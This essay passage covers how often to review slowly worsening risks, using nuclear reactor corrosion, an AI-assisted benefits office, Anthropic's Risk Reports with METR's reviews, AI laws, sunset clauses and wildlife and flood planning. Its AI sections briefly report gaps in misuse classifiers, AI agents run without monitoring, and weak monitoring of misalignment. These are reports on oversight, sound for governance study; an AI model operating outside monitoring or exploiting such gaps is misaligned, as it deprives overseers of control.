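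A crack that hasn't gone all the way through a pipe causes no leak, so a leak alarm could not have found these cracks. EDF went on to check other reactors. Simon (2024), in *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, told American regulators that by February 2024 EDF had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks more than 2 millimetres deep. The pipe walls are 20 to 25 millimetres thick, and cautious calculations suggest that a crack becomes dangerous at a depth of about 5 to 7 millimetres. Most of the cracks were shallower than 6 millimetres, but one at the Penly plant was 23 millimetres deep.

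Simon, an official at the French nuclear regulator ASN, calls the discovery accidental. That is fair, but chance discoveries like this are more likely when people regularly examine parts that nobody suspects.

The reviews had also missed some of the damage. EDF had inspected the two similar reactors at Chooz in 2019 and 2020, but shut both down for further checks after the discovery at Civaux, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system* (2021). Chooz B2 had the same problem. Because EDF had kept its old ultrasound results, it could then recheck them for signals that inspectors had dismissed as spurious, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022). NEI Magazine has since reported possible new corrosion at Civaux 2, in pipes that EDF had already repaired.

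### How Davis-Besse got used to a leak

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through 6.63 inches (17 centimetres) of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. According to the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), over an area of 20 to 30 square inches, only a thin stainless steel lining that was not designed for the purpose still held back the reactor's cooling water.

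The acid came from cooling water that leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid. The plant had a threshold safeguard, a limit of one gallon a minute on leaks from unidentified sources. Apart from some months in 1998 and 1999, the leakage rarely exceeded 20% of this limit. But it rose about tenfold in late 1998, and even after a repair in 1999 it was three to five times its earlier average. A baseline frozen at that average would have made the change obvious. The rules did not say what to do about an increase that stayed below the limit.

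The staff saw other signs and got used to them, an example of normalization of deviance. Boric acid from the leaks coated the plant's air coolers. Workers cleaned them in November 1998 and another 27 times by May 2001, and an engineer began the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as the last one was done. Dirt also clogged the radiation monitors meant to detect leaks, disabling them hundreds of times. The plant installed air filters and asked the NRC to relax the rules on the monitors, and the NRC did so in November 1999.

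Davis-Besse also had scheduled inspections, but these were not enough. Workers examined the lid during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000 without ever removing all the acid deposits they found. They regarded removing the deposits as decontamination work rather than a safety task, and had limited time for it.

A discovery at another plant led to the inspection that finally exposed the damage at Davis-Besse. In 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, and the NRC asked other plants to check theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until the next refuelling. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down, then let the plant run until 16 February 2002. The inspection found cracks, and during a repair one nozzle tipped over because the steel that should have held it was gone.

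The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) describes what followed. The operating company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running. When the NRC allowed a restart in 2004, it required yearly assessments by an outside organisation for five years. In 2010 another inspection that the NRC required found new cracks in the nozzles before they had caused similar damage.

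A ten-year review might not have saved the lid. Tests had shown that boric acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year. At that speed it would get through the lid in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuellings.

### Choosing the interval

The right interval depends on how fast the hazard grows and how long the remedy takes. Suppose the benefits office holds a review every 26 weeks. In week 26, the average override rate over the last quarter will be about 11%, one percentage point below the frozen baseline. The office could also plant 400 errors in the weeks before the review. If the officers' loss of skill explains the whole decline, they will catch about 71% of the planted errors instead of 80%. That difference is about 2.9 standard errors if the original test also used 400 errors. The manager will have good evidence of a decline and 14 weeks left to start the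 training.

A yearly review would give stronger evidence in week 52, but 12 weeks too late.

The half-yearly review succeeds partly by luck, because the decline happened to begin when the office started its schedule. To be safe whenever a decline begins, the time between reviews, T, must satisfy

T ≤ H − R − m − V

where H is the time from the start of the decline to the harm, R is the time the remedy takes, m is how long a decline must last before reviewers can distinguish it from chance, and V is the time from the start of a review to a decision. In the office, H is 80 weeks, R is 40 and m is about 26. If a review takes one week, T can be at most 13 weeks.

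To act in time, the office has to begin a review 26 to 39 weeks after the decline starts. It needs quarterly reviews to be sure that one falls in this 13-week period. If the decline is equally likely to start in any week, half-yearly reviews will fall in the period half the time, and yearly reviews a quarter of the time.

Slow reviews are a problem too. The IAEA's draft allows up to three years for a periodic safety review, which may be acceptable for a review done once a decade. But if the office took 15 weeks to complete the review that began in week 26, it would not finish until week 41.

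For the override rate alone, a weekly CUSUM is better than any of these schedules. Reviews matter more for things that have no detector, such as the supply of people who can train others. H and m may be unknown for these, but the office can usually estimate R, and anything that takes years to rebuild deserves an early review.

Very frequent reviews can become superficial. Anthropic originally had to test its models at least every three months. In 2024 it reported finishing one round three days late to give its teams time to improve the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change was reasonable for the quality of the tests, but it also meant a model could improve for twice as long between them.

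### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The second, published in August 2026, covers February to July in 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

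Neither disclosure concerns a model crossing a capability threshold, so a company that reported only when a model crossed one might never have published either.

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. METR (2026) examined the first report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had a small sample and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

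In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view of the second report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to its models' limited abilities rather than to its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on material left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

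METR returned to the subject of automated research two weeks later, on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, the review came too late to serve as an early warning, because almost four months had passed since 15 July.

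### Review duties in law

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They also normally send the state summaries of internal risk every three months. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. This gives outsiders a dated record of every significant revision, but the developer reviews itself and decides what needs updating.

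The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to check its lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses once a year. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

An office like the one in the example would probably have a separate duty under the Act, because deciding who gets public benefits is a high-risk use. Before first using such a system, a public body must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights and describe how staff will oversee it. The body must update the assessment if it considers that any part has changed or is out of date. The Act sets no date for reviewing the assessment, so a manager who has not noticed the officers losing practice has no reason to review it.

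### Are these intervals short enough for AI?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing which experiments to run on eight research tasks. On this measure of research ability, the models' efficiency (how much they achieve with a given amount of computing power) has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

| Time between reviews | Example | Growth in efficiency if the trend continued |
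|---|---|---|
| 3 months | SB 53 summaries, Risk Reports at their most frequent | 2 times |
| 6 months | Risk Reports at their least frequent | 4 times |
| 1 year | SB 53 framework reviews, the EU's check of its lists | 16 times |
| 4 years | The EU's evaluation of the whole Act | About 65,000 times |

The last figure is implausible, since such trends rarely last four years. But even the six-month figure means a report could be badly out of date before the next one is due. METR's October review came 14 weeks after 15 July, slightly more than one doubling time.

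However, an AI model's skill at choosing experiments doesn't measure human influence. Offices and ministries change much more slowly than models, so a yearly review of how much they delegate may be adequate even if a yearly review of the models isn't. But the remedy may also be slow. Suppose people would lose influence over five years, a new law would take three years to pass and enforce, and reviewers would need a year of data and six months to reach a decision. The formula then gives a maximum interval of six months.

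Faster progress reduces H and may also increase m. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If both changes continue, a schedule that is adequate now could become too slow. Reviewers should therefore recalculate the interval at each review. They also need a way to start a review early, as Anthropic has with its updates on individual models between Risk Reports.

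### Keeping a review from becoming a formality

Reviewers who work for the organisation may have got used to the same things as their colleagues. Outsiders are more likely to question those things, but what they can see and publish depends on their terms of access. For the October review, METR's team saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not ask for any redactions. For the November review, METR had extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether they mattered to its findings. This is an improvement because readers can tell when something important is missing.

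Who picks the reviewers also matters. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The company still makes the initial selection of reviewers, but the trust must approve it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own AI. Claude may well spot mistakes, but it can't replace an outside reviewer, because the assessment is about whether models like Claude can be trusted.

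Reviewers also need a fixed reference. The IAEA recommends comparing against current standards, which works well when standards are getting stricter but poorly if every organisation has been relaxing its standards together. Between its first two Risk Reports, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds may be better, but anyone comparing the two reports should also ask how the latest models would have fared under the old ones.

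A more basic difficulty for AI is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore worries that talk of auditing is premature. METR often has to judge whether an argument is convincing, without the decades of agreed standards that nuclear reviewers have. Until such standards exist for AI, publishing the evidence is probably more useful than publishing a verdict.

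### Approval that lapses unless somebody renews it

An organisation can receive a critical review and change nothing. A sunset clause makes this harder, because the law, power or agency it covers expires on a set date unless legislators or officials renew it. Such clauses have a mixed record.

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than 45 years. The Act also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for decades. In Britain, Parliament rushed through "temporary" powers against terrorism in 1974 and kept renewing or re-enacting them until permanent legislation replaced them about 25 years later.

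The expiry dates in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had a different result. Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring surveillance provisions permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two. One of those two was the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed this use, the provision lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress restored it only after banning bulk collection. Without his disclosures, Congress might have routinely extended it again at the deadline.

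Most Texas state agencies expire about every 12 years unless the legislature renews them, and a commission's staff study each agency beforehand. The state has abolished or merged dozens of agencies this way. But automatic expiry can also remove something useful by mistake. In 2019, legislators failed to agree on a bill to renew the board that licenses plumbers, and the governor had to keep the board running with an emergency order.

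These cases suggest that a deadline works best when someone gathers new evidence before it and when the people who renew a power are not the ones who use it. An American president who renews an emergency, by contrast, extends their own powers.

The AI Act has a similar rule for a few products. When an independent body must certify a high-risk AI system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, and renewing it requires a reassessment. But most suppliers of high-risk systems for public services may assess their own products, so the software in the benefits office would probably never need a certificate.

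The office could still make its permission to use AI drafts expire every quarter unless someone outside the office renews it. Stopping all use of drafts when a review is late would leave claimants waiting for money they need, and everyone would know that the manager could never let that happen. A more credible rule would require officers to decide a fifth of claims without drafts until the late review is finished. That would give the manager a reason to finish on time, and officers would get some practice working without drafts if the review ran late.

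## Turning a slow trend into a decision

People can detect a slow decline early and still fail to act on it. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat that lived only on that remote Australian island, was common until 1984. Researchers then followed its decline for 15 years until it died out. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) describes what researchers and officials did in that time.

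| Date | What researchers found or advised | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 and 1998 | Surveys showed a marked decline | Listed the bat as endangered in 2001 |
| 2005 and 2006 | Numbers had fallen by over 80% since 1994, and scientists urged the minister to capture the remaining bats for breeding | Paid for some research and changed the listing to critically endangered |
| January 2009 | As few as 20 bats remained, and the species would probably be extinct by June without an immediate capture | Recommended a trial on a similar species, then set up a working group in February |
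| 28 June 2009 | The working group recommended capture | Agreed on 1 July |
| August 2009 | Searchers detected a single bat, and last heard it on 26 August | Announced in September that the rescue had failed |

The trial on another species was hardly necessary, since people had known for over 40 years how to keep pipistrelles in captivity. Eight scientists and a group of volunteers spent four weeks on the island without catching a bat, according to Scientific American's *Last chance to save the Christmas Island bat fails*.

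In 2006 the government could have started captive breeding, continued to study the threats, or openly given up on the bat and spent the money on other species. In effect it postponed the decision, and the bat was "monitored to extinction". Martin and colleagues accept that giving up might have been reasonable, since money was short and breeding might have failed, but there is no sign that anyone considered that option and chose it.

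They contrast the bat with the orange-bellied parrot, which had a recovery team of officials, scientists and volunteers. In March 2010 the team learned that the parrot would probably be extinct in the wild within three to five years. It decided to strengthen the captive population and work began within a day. The parrot's recovery plan listed actions to take in response to monitoring results, while the bat's plan was mainly for more monitoring and research.

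This comparison is suggestive but far from a controlled test, because the parrot is brightly coloured and popular, and about 170 were already in captivity. Lindy Lumsden, one of the paper's authors, had surveyed the bats and called for their capture, so the paper is partly one side's account of a dispute.

### Working back from the harm

Planners preparing for rising seas try to prevent such delays by setting a decision date in advance. They name the condition they want to avoid, estimate when it will arrive, and subtract the time the remedy takes. The result is the decision point, the last date someone can choose the remedy and still have it working in time.

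The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that protects London against storm tides, is one example. England's Environment Agency expects it to stop giving the required protection in about 2070. A replacement or major upgrade takes many years to design and build, so the agency plans to choose one by 2040, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

The Environment Agency reviews ten indicators every five years, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes, and updates the whole plan every ten years. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that the sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. When such figures change, the agency moves its deadlines but keeps the heights to which it must raise the walls. Its first full review brought the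 decision on the barrier forward from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for raising the walls upstream from 2065 to 2050.

The decision may now be due sooner. In August 2026, the agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review, and The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates close more often than expected. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. In that case, the decision would be due between 2020 and 2030, so the deadline may already have passed. If construction took only 20 years, the decision would be due between 2030 and 2040. The agency says it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

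Planners can also gain time by delaying the harm. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more tides, and better forecasts would prevent some unnecessary closures. The agency considers an average of 50 closures a year manageable. The Financial Times reported that closures could reach that number by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

### Nineteen weeks in the benefits office

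In the benefits office, the override rate becomes unsafe in week 80 and the officers' training takes 40 weeks, so the decision is due by week 40.

| Detector | Average week of the signal | Weeks left before the decision is due |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 21 | 19 |
| 3-point rule | 31 | 9 |

Suppose the office spends two weeks looking for simple explanations, such as an unusual batch of claims, and then plants 50 errors a week for eight weeks. These 400 errors would show the officers' loss of skill as clearly as the half-yearly review would. After a CUSUM signal in week 21, the manager would have the results in week 31, with nine weeks left to find trainers and get the money approved.

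After a 3-point signal in week 31, the same investigation would end in week 41, a week too late. The manager could shorten it, because the decline would be larger by then and easier to confirm, but hardly any time would remain for the arrangements. The CUSUM may also signal later than average, but it will very probably signal by week 30, which leaves just enough time for a ten-week investigation.

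The manager doesn't know the 8% limit, so can't calculate the week 40 deadline directly. Instead, the office can decide what percentage of wrong decisions it is willing to send out. If 15% of drafts are still wrong, a limit of 7% wrong decisions means an override rate of 8%, which gives the same deadline. A limit of 6% means an override rate of 9%, which the office reaches in week 60, so the decision would be due by week 20, before the CUSUM usually signals. An office with that limit would need a quicker remedy or would have to start training without waiting for proof.

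The speed of the decline is uncertain too. Even if the manager knew the decline began in week 0, the estimate in week 31 would be 0.05 points a week with a standard error of about 0.01. At 0.07 points a week, the rate would reach 8% in week 57, and the decision would have been due in week 17. The manager therefore can't rule out already being late. In its ten-year review, the Environment Agency dealt with similar uncertainty by using the highest projected rate of sea-level rise. The office could likewise plan for the faster decline, at least for steps that are easy to reverse.

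### Who owns the signal, and what it sets in motion

The people who knew most about the bat had no authority to order its capture, and the officials who could order it worked in a large agency with many layers. Martin and colleagues found the same problem with the po'ouli, a Hawaiian bird. By the time anyone decided to capture the birds, only three were left.

Magnus Ekengren, one of the researchers who defined the creeping crisis, lists unclear responsibility among the reasons governments fail to act. In *Creeping crises in the Baltic Sea Region* (2026), he recommends giving visionary leaders more power and long-term contracts, but also describes relying on a few such people as part of the problem. A post with written duties is probably safer, because it still exists after a visionary leader leaves. The Thames plan gives organisations tasks with deadlines. For example, under the Environment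 Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*, the agency is responsible for reviewing the options by 2030 and choosing one with its partners by 2040.

The benefits office manager is a poor choice to be responsible for acting on the signal, because training takes officers away from the queue of claims the manager has to clear. An official in the department above would have less reason to delay. That official needs money for an investigation and the right to request a decision, by a set date, from whoever can pay for the training.

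*Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021), from the New Zealand climate adaptation research programme Deep South Challenge, distinguishes a signal, which starts a review, from a trigger, which starts the next planned action. The office could use more than two steps, so that weak evidence leads to cheap measures.

| Evidence | What happens |
|---|---|
| The CUSUM passes its threshold | The owner checks the data, and the office starts planting 50 errors a week |
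| After four weeks of tests, the share caught is two standard errors below the original | The office reserves trainers and gives every officer some claims without drafts |
| After eight weeks, it is nearly three standard errors below | Training starts |
| The deadline arrives and the results are still unclear | Training starts unless the person in charge records a reason to wait and a new date |

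The last row is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened to the bat. An official may still decide against training, but delaying the decision no longer has the same effect as deciding against it.

### How to treat false alarms

An early trigger will sometimes lead to action that turns out to be unnecessary. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, concluded that planners can set triggers that will almost certainly come in time, but will struggle to avoid acting too soon. Raso and colleagues, in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, choose triggers by weighing action that people later regret against action they fail to take.

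The office can roughly estimate when to start training its officers. Let C be the cost of training and L the harm it would prevent if the decline is real. Training is worthwhile on average if the probability that the decline is real exceeds C/L. If the harm is ten times the cost, the office should start once that probability passes 10%. It would then often train officers who didn't need it, which is awkward to explain afterwards, so it should publish its reasoning beforehand.

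A false alarm at the first step leads only to a few weeks of testing. The owner should call an alarm false only with positive evidence, such as officers still catching about 80% of planted errors, and should then record the cause, reset the running total to zero and leave the baseline at 12%. If weeks are independent, a second alarm within a year would be hard to attribute to chance. If the investigation finds that the drafts have improved, the alarm detected a real but harmless change, and the office needs a new baseline, not a less sensitive detector.

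### Showing people a slow trend

The person who decides about the training may see only a chart, and the type of chart can affect how serious the trend seems. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 799 people in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. Some participants saw a graph of winter temperatures in a fictional town, while others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two sets of data.

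People who saw the lake data rated climate change's effect on the town higher than people who saw the temperature data did. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, reports that the lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, and that real lake data gave similar results.

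In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it happened. Liu and colleagues call this shift an "illusion" because the underlying trend was gradual.

The benefits office could mark each week when the override rate was below 11%. A steady office would have about two such weeks in a 13-week quarter. The declining office would have about three in the first quarter, six or seven in the second and ten in the third. A busy official would probably grasp these counts faster than a noisy line that slopes slightly downwards.

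However, a yes-or-no chart discards information, so the detector should keep using the full figures. The official might also look for a cause in the week when the marks seem to begin, although nothing special happened then. Anyone who chooses the cut-off after seeing the data can make the trend look better or worse. The office should fix the cut-off in advance and show the ordinary graph alongside the chart.

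The experiments measured how large a change seemed, and the researchers leave for future work whether such charts lead to action. The history of the bat suggests that a better chart may not be enough, since the government already knew in 2006 about a fall of more than 80%.

### When those who must act depend on the system

The hardest case is when the people who must act can no longer manage without the system they are monitoring. In the benefits office, officers in training decide fewer claims, so the queue grows, and the easiest way to shorten it is to approve the AI's drafts faster. The department may already have spent the money it saved by using AI. If the office also uses the AI to analyse its override rate, it may have nobody who can check the result.

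Dependence can also slow the remedy. Suppose experienced trainers leave, and training takes one week longer for every four weeks that pass. A programme that starts in week t then takes 40 + t/4 weeks, so it must start by week 32 to finish by week 80. The CUSUM would leave 11 weeks for an investigation, and the 3-point rule would leave one.

It is therefore best to prepare the remedy while people can still do without the system. The parrot team could act within a day partly because others had started a captive population in 1986. The Environment Agency doesn't yet know which option it will choose for the barrier, so it wants to secure rights to the land each one would need. In week 0, the benefits office could contract trainers and set aside money that nobody may spend on the queue. Someone outside the office could calculate the CUSUM in a spreadsheet.

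Such preparations can fail if the people they bind are free to cancel them. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause. A body that doesn't use the office's AI, such as a public auditor, should therefore hold the money and have the power to order the training. This works for one office, but across a whole country the auditors, regulators and ministries might all come to depend on similar AI. The government would then have to pay at least one body to keep working without AI. This would look like a waste of money for years, and some governments would probably stop paying.

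Starting after the decision point is still much better than never starting, as long as somebody can still teach the officers.
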